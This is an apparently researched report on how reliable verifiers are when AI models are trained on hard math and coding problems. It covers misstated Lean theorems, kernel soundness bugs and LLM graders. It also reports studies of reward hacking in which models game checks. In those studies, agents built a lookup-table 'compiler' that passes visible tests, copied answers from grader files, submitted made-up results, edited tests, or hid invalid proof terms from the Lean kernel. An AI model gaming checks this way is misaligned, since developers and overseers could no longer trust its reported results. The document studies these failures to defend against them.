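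No command can show whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a short but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles the statement without an error. A verifier that used it would reject every response, including a perfect proof of Fermat's actual theorem.

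Other conventions cause similar trouble. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note that Lean gives every arithmetic operation a value, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, 2 divided by 0 is 0, and the real square root of −1 is 0.

A mistake can also make a statement far too easy. Suppose a problem concerns an endless sequence *W* whose shortest repeating block has length *N*, and asks for a difficult proof about *W*. A sequence has period *N* if *W*(*i* + *N*) = *W*(*i*) for every *i*. Someone translates the assumptions as follows:

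- *N* is positive, and *W* has period *N*.
- No natural number smaller than *N* is a period of *W*.

The second assumption covers 0, because 0 is a natural number smaller than *N*. But *W*(*i* + 0) = *W*(*i*) for every sequence, so 0 is always a period. No sequence can satisfy both assumptions, so the theorem is vacuously true, meaning that it holds only because there are no sequences it applies to. To prove it, a model only has to point out the contradiction, from which any conclusion follows, even 1 = 2. Requiring the smaller period to be positive would fix the mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems.

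### Which misstatements earn rewards

A false formal statement wastes computing time but produces no rewards, because every response fails. If the statement is too weak, the kernel accepts proofs that don't solve the intended problem, so most misstatements that produce rewards are harmful.

Misstated theorems also matter more when the other theorems are hard. Suppose 10 of 1,000 formal statements are trivial by mistake, and a model attempts each statement once and always proves the trivial ones. If it proves half of the other 990, about 2% of the accepted proofs are of misstated theorems. If it proves only 1% of them, it gets about 10 real proofs and 10 trivial ones, so the share rises to about half. This is the same precision calculation as before, but with errors spread across problems instead of responses.

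The effect on training is probably smaller than these shares suggest. Once a model proves a trivial statement in all 16 of its attempts, GRPO no longer reinforces those proofs. The model also learns to look for contradictions in the assumptions, but this fails on correctly stated theorems. A test suite that misses errors is worse in this respect, because the same kind of careless program may pass on many problems.

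In an early case, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Harmonic's theorem-proving system Aristotle resolved one of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than he intended. Nobody had noticed that this version was weaker until Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for common mistakes. When a program finds a risky expression, such as a division, it tries to prove that the risky case cannot occur and reports a finding if it cannot prove this. Other programs search for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. Across 13 released versions of five benchmarks, the programs reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of the fault.

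These totals count the same mistake repeatedly when it appears in several versions of a benchmark. The table therefore shows one version of each.

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench's high count comes almost entirely from 199 findings about axioms. These probably reflect how its files declare the problems, since only 9 of its proven faults are of other kinds. Without the axiom findings, the number of proven faults is 1% to 3% of the number of problems in every benchmark. Many of the unproven findings may be false alarms, because a program can miss a safeguard that a human reader would recognize.

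The rates don't rise with the level of the mathematics. ProofNet, which contains undergraduate exercises, has a lower rate than FormalMath, which also includes high-school problems. But the programs mostly check for arithmetic traps, which are less common in abstract mathematics, and they can't detect whether a translator left out a condition. One ProofNet statement doesn't require a vector space to be finite-dimensional, although the textbook exercise states this condition and the result depends on it. So ProofNet's low rate is weak evidence that its statements are accurate.

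Ammanamanchi and colleagues also looked for mistakes in meaning by giving language models the original problem and its Lean translation. They tested this on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real, so a person would still have had to review a long list. The models detected missing conditions much more reliably than mistranslations.

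Some of the faults had made the benchmarks harder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove and tested two small theorem-proving models on them. Neither model had solved any of the originals, but after the corrections one solved 3 and the other solved 2. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores on ProofNet. An overall score can therefore look plausible even when it combines both kinds of error.

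### Harder mathematics needs longer statements

School and contest problems use concepts that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already defines, but research mathematics often needs new definitions, which become part of the statement. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) rated 207 papers from a leading journal by how hard it would be to state their main theorems in Lean. The scale runs from level 1, where Mathlib has all the definitions, to level 5, where writing them would be a major research project. They wrote statements for 50 of the papers by hand and published them for others to prove.

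| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Statements written | Proved in Lean by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | – |

Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed every statement. Browning and colleagues then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. With a sample this small, the underlying error rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The models also found seven theorems for which the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In one case, an inequality compared a positive number with a logarithm that could be zero.

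The 22% error rate is surprisingly high given that experts wrote and reviewed these statements and mostly chose papers whose theorems were easy to state. Browning and colleagues don't report errors by difficulty level, so the rate isn't evidence of a trend with difficulty. They also mention FormalConjectures, a large collection of mostly open problems, which has had 511 corrections to its 3,604 statements. That is at most 14% of the statements, but it counts only the mistakes people have found, and the two collections were reviewed differently.

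The table also shows that stating a theorem and proving it are separate difficulties. Models proved every theorem at level 2 but only 28 of the 36 at level 1. Some theorems about finite groups are easy to state but depend on a classification whose proof runs to more than ten thousand pages. Lean can provide a reliable reward for proving theorems like these, even though they are extremely hard. Most of the other 157 papers had no formal statement to prove, so any measured error rate excludes the theorems that are hardest to state.

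Xena gives two examples of how long a statement can be. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. If one line in a thousand contained a mistake that changed the meaning, a 20-line statement would be correct 98% of the time and a 5,600-line statement less than 1% of the time. Real mistakes are not spread this evenly, but longer statements have more places where one can occur.

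A successful proof gives some protection against wrong definitions. Under the classification, every finite simple group appears in a certain list. If a definition in the list described the wrong group, the right one would be missing, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. Xena calls the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. But if a definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept that proof too, so a person still has to check for definitions that are too loose.

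Research proofs also build on other papers. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56 (2026)* describes a Lean proof in geometry that took published results as assumptions. If any of these had been false as translated into Lean, the main theorem would have been vacuously true, much like the one about repeating sequences. The researchers tested the assumptions by having a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to derive a contradiction or prove something stronger than they thought possible. The agent did neither, but it found wrong claims in two of the published sources. The researchers then began proving the assumptions in Lean, which removes this risk for each assumption proved.

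A model's ability to find such errors may depend on whose work it is checking. *AI4SLT (2026)*, a project on the theory of machine learning, reports three false Lean statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI system working on them. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. In the work by Browning and colleagues, the models reviewed statements written by people and caught errors those people had missed. These models were also newer than the one in AI4SLT. A developer would be wise to use an independent reviewer and to treat a long series of failed proofs as a reason to check the statement.

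Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the theorem of interest. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results. A verifier that checked only whether a paper came with valid Lean code would have accepted even the papers whose main theorem was missing from the code.

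### Flaws in the checking software

The guarantee also depends on the software. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let the proof-search command `apply?` report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, relied on this bug. The bug was outside the kernel, so a stricter check of the finished proof would have caught it.

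A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check certain unused parts of a definition. A model could hide an invalid expression there, make the kernel accept a contradiction, and use it to prove any theorem.

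For extra assurance, users can recheck a proof with a separate program. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had just fixed. The proof's invalid expression was hidden in a form that neither program detected. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

Lean also has a tool, comparator, for checking proofs by people or models that may be trying to cheat. The developer writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, then confirms that it proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. This prevents a model from changing the theorem or attacking the surrounding software, but it cannot protect against a faulty kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean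 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug behind the Collatz proof could be exploited even with comparator. Another flaw, which Patrick Hulin found a week earlier with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, did not affect comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

An independent proof checker can catch errors that the main kernel misses, though the two can share a mistake. On July 30, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no such catch, and he doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble. Two cases emerged three weeks later. *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI found with internal models. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for it, and nanoda, an independent checker, rejected both. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on another flaw fixed in the same release.

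By October 2026, the protection was considerably better. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but not in the compiler or other software that runs it. The developers therefore also translated con-leche into another programming language, where the same fault is unlikely to occur.

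None of these flaws depends on the difficulty of the theorem, although a model has the most to gain from an exploit on a theorem it cannot prove. Proof size may matter too. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another project has more than 50 million. De Moura says the current method of using external kernels does not scale to projects this large. The largest proofs may therefore get fewer independent checks than ordinary ones, but a training run would more often involve much shorter proofs.

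### Graders on hard problems

A grading model has no kernel to rely on, and its errors vary with difficulty. In Zhou and colleagues' study of 12 benchmarks, graders rejected correct answers more often on harder problems but showed no clear trend in catching wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues read the graders' reasoning to find the cause, and saw that the graders often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On hard problems the graders' own solutions were more often wrong, so they rejected correct responses that didn't match. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on the hard problems.

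Some of the rest may have another explanation. The study counts a response as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is invalid. Such responses make up a larger share of right answers on hard problems, as the formula for lucky guesses showed. A grader that rejects one for its bad reasoning is correct by the standards of proof grading, but the study counts the rejection as an error. The fall in the true positive rate may therefore overstate how much worse graders would do on proofs. It could also understate it, because a wrong final answer can reveal an error that would be much harder to notice in a proof whose conclusion is given in advance.

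On math problems that models solved 10% to 30% of the time, the average of the true positive and true negative rates leveled off at only about 65% as graders became more capable, which is a Youden index of 0.3. On hard problems in natural-language reasoning, the graders did worse than chance, which makes the index negative. Apart from GPT-4o, these models had at most 72 billion parameters, and today's graders are much better. Zhou and colleagues found the same fall in recognition of correct answers with reasoning models, but the detection of wrong answers behaved differently.

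Wrong responses were harder to detect when a stronger model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math responses by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from a different set of problems. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while stronger models more often made one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

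Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct response, the odds that a response is correct would rise by a factor of at most 3.1 for the weaker model and 1.2 for the stronger one once it was accepted. If each model solved a problem 1% of the time, at most about 3% of the weaker model's accepted responses would be correct, and about 1.2% of the stronger model's. The stronger model's accepted responses would be more likely to be correct than the weaker model's only on problems where its odds of being correct before grading are more than about 2.6 times as high.

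### Errors in every step

A complete proof gives a grader many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly objects to a valid step with probability *f* and detects an invalid one with probability *d*, independently at each step. It accepts a correct proof of *k* steps only if it never objects, and a proof with one invalid step only if it misses that step and accepts all the others:

$$\text{TPR} = (1-f)^k, \qquad \text{FPR} = (1-d)(1-f)^{k-1}$$

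With *f* at 1% and *d* at 80%, lengthening the proof has the following effect.

| Steps | Correct proofs accepted | Proofs with one error accepted | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 18% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 37% | 7% | 0.29 |

The grader rejects far more correct proofs when they are long, which resembles the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' results. But the ratio between the two acceptance rates is (1−*f*)/(1−*d*), or about 5, at any length. Longer proofs therefore reduce the number of rewards without lowering precision, as long as the solve rate stays the same. Precision falls when errors are subtle enough to reduce *d*. If *d* drops from 80% to 20%, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Making the grader more lenient so that it accepts more long proofs may also lower precision.

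Training a grader on expert scores, as Shao and colleagues did for DeepSeekMath-V2, can improve both probabilities, but it also makes the experts' judgment the standard. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on individual steps in math solutions, are wrong. If experts miss more errors in hard proofs, a grader can match their scores perfectly and still reward proofs that contain those errors. Shao and colleagues also trained another model to check the faults a grader reports. This helps against invented faults, but it can't catch faults that the grader fails to report.

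Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Graders can also accept responses that contain no argument. In another study they cite, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted responses consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o.

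In Lean, by contrast, most of the risk lies in the theorem statement. A developer can check it once, before training, and the result applies to every response. For 10,000 theorems, that means reading 10,000 statements. A training run can produce millions of responses, and a grading model could make a new mistake on any of them. Lean's advantage is largest when theorems are hard to prove but easy to state. When a statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions, reading it may take an expert longer than reading a written proof.

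### Using Lean to grade written proofs

A developer could combine the two methods by having a model translate each written proof into Lean, but every response would then carry a risk of mistranslation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a translation can compile even when the original argument is wrong, because the translating model may change the argument to make it work. In one example, they argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, does not follow the written proof.

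If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the written proof is wrong. A mismatch between the two proofs matters when the reward is meant for the written one. A better translator could then make verification less reliable, because it would be more able to repair a faulty argument without anyone noticing, and the model that wrote the argument would receive the reward.

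Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a task formally harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't indicate how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary proof. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so almost one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, even with a formal checker at the end.

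## Experiments that make tasks harder and watch how models pass

Some experiments make a task harder and record whether natural false positives or exploits become more common, whereas an audit counts a verifier's mistakes. Most of these experiments use models that have finished training, so they show how models respond to a flawed verifier but not what models would learn from one during training.

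### Testing features separately and together

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The reference programs have about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. An agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover a single feature. Held-out tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test might run one query that does all three. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference program passes both suites. The gap between the two suites is the share of visible tests the agent's program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes.

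Single-feature tests cover less of a large program because the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. A program with *n* features has *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 features and 4,950 for 100. With one test per feature, the small program has 4.5 pairs per test and the large one has 49.5. Coverage falls even faster in SpecBench because its visible test suites barely grow with program size. They average 53 tests for programs under 10,000 lines and 54 for programs over 25,000 lines, although the larger programs are about nine times as long.

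The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on tasks of every size, but the gap grew with code size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and small and large tasks also differ in programming language. Seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python, whereas the largest use C or Go. The study has roughly 2,000 runs but only 30 tasks, so a few unusual large tasks could strongly affect the trend.

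Stronger models had smaller gaps because they scored about the same as weaker models on the visible tests but much better on the held-out tests. This agrees with the audits of contest tests, where stronger models' accepted programs were more often correct.

### Honest failures in the gap

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but a gap can also appear when the agent isn't trying to cheat. An agent might write separate code for joining and grouping that passes the test for each but fails when a query groups rows by a column from the joined table. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent didn't do this deliberately, and when they inspected the programs, they found such failures much more common than deliberate exploits.

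Deliberate exploits did occur, however. Asked to build a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognized each test program and printed the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program managing the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A training algorithm that used this score as the reward would reinforce the lookup table for the same reason.

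A gap can arise without any exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 built another C compiler under human supervision, without using SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It failed mostly on held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs.

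Showing the agents tests of combinations cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Missing tests were therefore not the whole problem, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that some combinations are hard to implement. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either.

SpecBench is therefore better evidence about natural false positives than about exploits, since it doesn't report how often exploits occur at each program size.

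### Puzzles with the same loophole at every level

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier whose flaw stays the same as the problems get harder. Each of its 1,000 logic puzzles describes some trains and their cars, shows which trains go east, and asks for a short rule that explains why. A correct rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier applies the rule to the trains and checks whether it picks out the right ones. A response that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, which is the loophole described in the earlier discussion of exploits.

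To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, kept properties such as color the same, and checked the response again. They count a response as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming but fails after it, because a real rule doesn't depend on the names. Some shortcuts looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, then listed those cars by name.

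Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts across all models in complexity levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20, though their results table adds up to 41 and 459. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, produced most of them. Without it, the table's totals still rise from 4 to 128.

The published results also let readers calculate the verifier's precision, counting a response as correct only if it still passes after the renaming.

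| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 100% | 89% | 65% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 99% | 99% | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100% | 83% | 17% | 4% |

Much of this fall in precision occurred because models found the correct rule less often on harder puzzles, which is also the main reason they used more shortcuts. The share of unsolved puzzles on which a model used a shortcut changed less. Between levels 11–15 and 16–20, it rose from 35% to 42% for GPT-5 Mini at high effort and from 67% to 76% for GPT-5 Nano, but fell slightly, from 11% to 9%, for GPT-5 Mini at medium effort.

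Difficulty alone doesn't produce shortcuts. GPT-4o solved only 1% of the hardest puzzles, those in the top five levels, and never used a shortcut. GPT-5 Mini solved only 8% of them at low reasoning effort and also used no shortcuts. It used 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort, where it solved 44% of the hardest puzzles. More reasoning therefore led to both more correct rules and more shortcuts.

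Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in any model they classed as trained without RLVR, although they had to guess how OpenAI's models were trained. RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts, since two of the three OLMo models, including OLMo-3 32B, used none. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had more RLVR training than OLMo-3 32B and used 13.

To test whether the verifier causes the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. The first run used the original check, and the second checked responses after renaming. In the first run, the model's scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the other leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the two scores stayed close throughout.

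This is strong evidence that the loophole caused the shortcuts, although it comes from a single pair of runs. The runs didn't vary difficulty, so they don't show whether training on harder puzzles would have produced shortcuts sooner.

### Harder versions of the same job

In the train puzzles, a model only needs to write a list. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs that involve using a computer, such as cleaning data, searching logs and making programs faster. In one task, the model had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. Searching the log takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found the answers in a file that the grader had left nearby and copied them in two calls.

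Thaman's exploit rate measures how often a model uses an improper method, not how often a verifier accepts wrong work, so it counts runs like this one even if the answer is correct. In another case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, which only looked for certain numbers and a model file, and submitted made-up numbers with an empty file.

Each task has a standard version and a hard one. The hard version has two to ten times as much data, along with misleading files, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. The same exploits are available in both versions. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard versions. Thaman attributes this to exploits becoming more attractive when honest work becomes complicated.

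Greater length could also explain much of the increase. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. If a model has a fixed chance of using an exploit at each call, and its exploit rate on the standard versions is *e*, its expected rate on the hard versions is

$$1 - (1-e)^{23/12}$$

The table compares this prediction with the results for seven of the models.

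| Model | Standard | Hard | Predicted from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

For the three models with the highest exploit rates here, length alone predicts an increase at least as large as the real one. For the models that rarely used exploits on standard tasks, rates rose more than length predicts, which fits Thaman's explanation better. But those increases come from few runs, and Thaman cautions that individual increases from near zero are not statistically significant. The prediction is also rough because it uses the same median lengths for every model.

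Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. A model can check its own work on the first four steps, but the grader checks the fifth using data the model cannot see. Thaman attributes the jump to this change, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of length itself. The experiment is also small, with five chains of each length per model, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to only about five chains across all 13 models.

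Removing opportunities to exploit the grader had a larger effect than making tasks harder. When Thaman restricted access to the grader's files and made its checks stricter, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed almost the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

### Tasks that only an exploit can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes existing coding tasks impossible to pass honestly by having Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 when the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, an extra test contradicts an existing one, for example by requiring the same function call to return both 4 and 5. The model is instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any faulty tests, so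 any pass counts as an exploit.

Models passed by editing the tests, recognizing a particular test input, counting calls to return different outputs for the same input, or returning an object that compares as equal to anything.

The study used 103 contest problems, each of which fits in a single file, and 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve whole software projects. On the one-off versions, GPT-5 used exploits on 2.9% of the contest problems and 76% of the repair tasks. Complexity may not explain all of this large gap, because in the main results models also had tools for editing files and running commands on the repair tasks but not on the contest problems. The contest problems are also simpler only in the sense of involving less code, since they all come from LiveCodeBench's "hard" category.

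The instructions had an even larger effect. The table shows how often GPT-5 used exploits on the conflicting versions under strict and loose instructions.

| Instructions | Contest problems | Repository tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: stop and report faulty tests | 1% | 54% |
| Loose: follow the specification and don't change the tests | over 85% | 66% |

With loose instructions, GPT-5 used exploits more often on the contest problems than on the repository tasks. The difference under strict instructions may therefore mean that GPT-5 follows such instructions less reliably in large projects, rather than that complexity generally makes exploits more attractive. Letting GPT-5 end a repository task by asking for human help reduced its exploit rate from 54% to 9%.

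Within the repository set, by contrast, models used exploits more often on tasks that were easier in the original benchmark. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a cheating model needs time to understand a complicated project. Since no honest solution can pass at any difficulty level in this experiment, greater difficulty can make an exploit harder to find or carry out, but it can't make honest work less rewarding.

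*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn reward hacking, provides similar evidence. After training, its models hacked less often on LeetCode problems than on the simpler HumanEval exercises. On LeetCode, at most 14% of the responses that passed the visible tests were hacks. The paper also concludes that exploits were harder to carry out on the more difficult problems. Difficult tasks can therefore make a weak verifier somewhat harder to exploit, though this effect probably shrinks as models become more capable.

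Exploits may also be harder to notice on complex tasks. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in transcripts of successful exploits. The models caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on contest problems but only 42% to 65% of those on repository tasks. In some of the missed cases, the cheating model had described the wrong behavior as a way to stay compatible with older code.

The impossible tests were less reliable for the larger projects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that reused the benchmark, found that the changes had broken the test files of 54 of 348 one-off repository tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. Some of the files no longer compiled. Only one file was broken among the 103 contest problems in each version. On a broken task, a model may edit the test file just to make it run, so the published rates for repository tasks don't measure only willingness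 to cheat.

Newer models still use exploits on impossible tasks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) ran the repository tasks on several recent Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and classified 5,980 sessions in which they cheated. In a similar test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview used exploits on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt discouraging them, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may contain as few as 40 problems.

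### Falling rates on a fixed benchmark

Most real tasks have an honest solution, even if the model can't find it. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 LiveCodeBench problems and full access to the test files. They used held-out tests, language-model judges and a check for edited files to look for exploits, then reviewed flagged cases by hand.

Nine of the problems had faulty tests. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property is a correct answer, but for the input 1 the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1. The table shows how often three coding agents hardcoded answers or tampered with the tests to pass.

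| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 |
| Share of all attempts | 1% | 33% |

Nine faulty problems produced more exploits than 145 sound ones. Faulty problems accumulate among those that models haven't solved, so they alone could make exploits more common at the hard end of a training set, even if models behave no differently on sound problems.

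Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote incomplete solutions to about a fifth of the sound problems. One program searched every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, on the assumption that 0 was usually right. Gabor and colleagues don't count these programs as reward hacking. Three of them passed both the visible and the held-out tests, so measuring the gap between two test suites, as SpecBench does, would have missed them.

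EvilGenie's 154 problems are all labeled "hard", so it can't compare exploit rates across difficulty levels, but it does compare models with different solve rates. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems used fewer exploits, and newer releases had lower exploit rates. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time across all the models. They also warn that a falling rate on a fixed benchmark may only mean that exploits now occur on harder tasks instead.

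Suppose a model uses an exploit on half of the problems it can't solve honestly. If it can't solve 40% of a benchmark, its exploit rate is 20%. A better model with the same tendency that can't solve 10% has a rate of 5%. On a harder benchmark where the better model can't solve 40%, its rate rises to 20%. To tell whether the tendency has changed, researchers need the exploit rate among problems the model can't solve honestly.

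*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) allows a rough version of this comparison. It checked for passes that broke the rules on selected tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another repository benchmark. Claude Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 tasks, 39 of them by breaking the rules. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 36, only 4 of them by breaking the rules. Fable 5 therefore broke the rules on 39 of the 57 tasks it didn't solve within them, and Fable 5.1 on 4 of 38. Improved ability can't explain most of the drop in violations, because Fable 5.1 failed many tasks without using an exploit.

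The evidence is less clear for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 71 of 104 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on none. But GPT-6 Astra solved about 92 of the tasks legitimately, so cheating could have raised its score on only about 12. It could cheat more often on a harder set.

### Separating difficulty from length and opportunity

To isolate the effect of difficulty, an experiment should make honest success less likely without adding work or changing the available exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes closest to this with the word-guessing game Wordle. Harder levels allow fewer guesses, so honest games don't get longer, and every level has the same two planted exploits, a hidden solution and a bug in the game's logic. Exploit rates rose steadily with difficulty for most of the models and games in the study. Each of the five models played only ten games at each level, so the exact rates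 are uncertain.

The study's other two games don't separate difficulty from length. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Extra shuffles in a sliding puzzle also tend to lengthen the solution.

| Experiment | What gets harder | Exploits stay the same | Honest work stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Wordle | Fewer guesses | Yes | Yes, or it gets shorter |
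| Helff and colleagues | More complex rules | Yes | No |
| Thaman, hard versions | More data, stricter limits | Mostly | No |
| Thaman, chains | More steps, then hidden checks | No | No |
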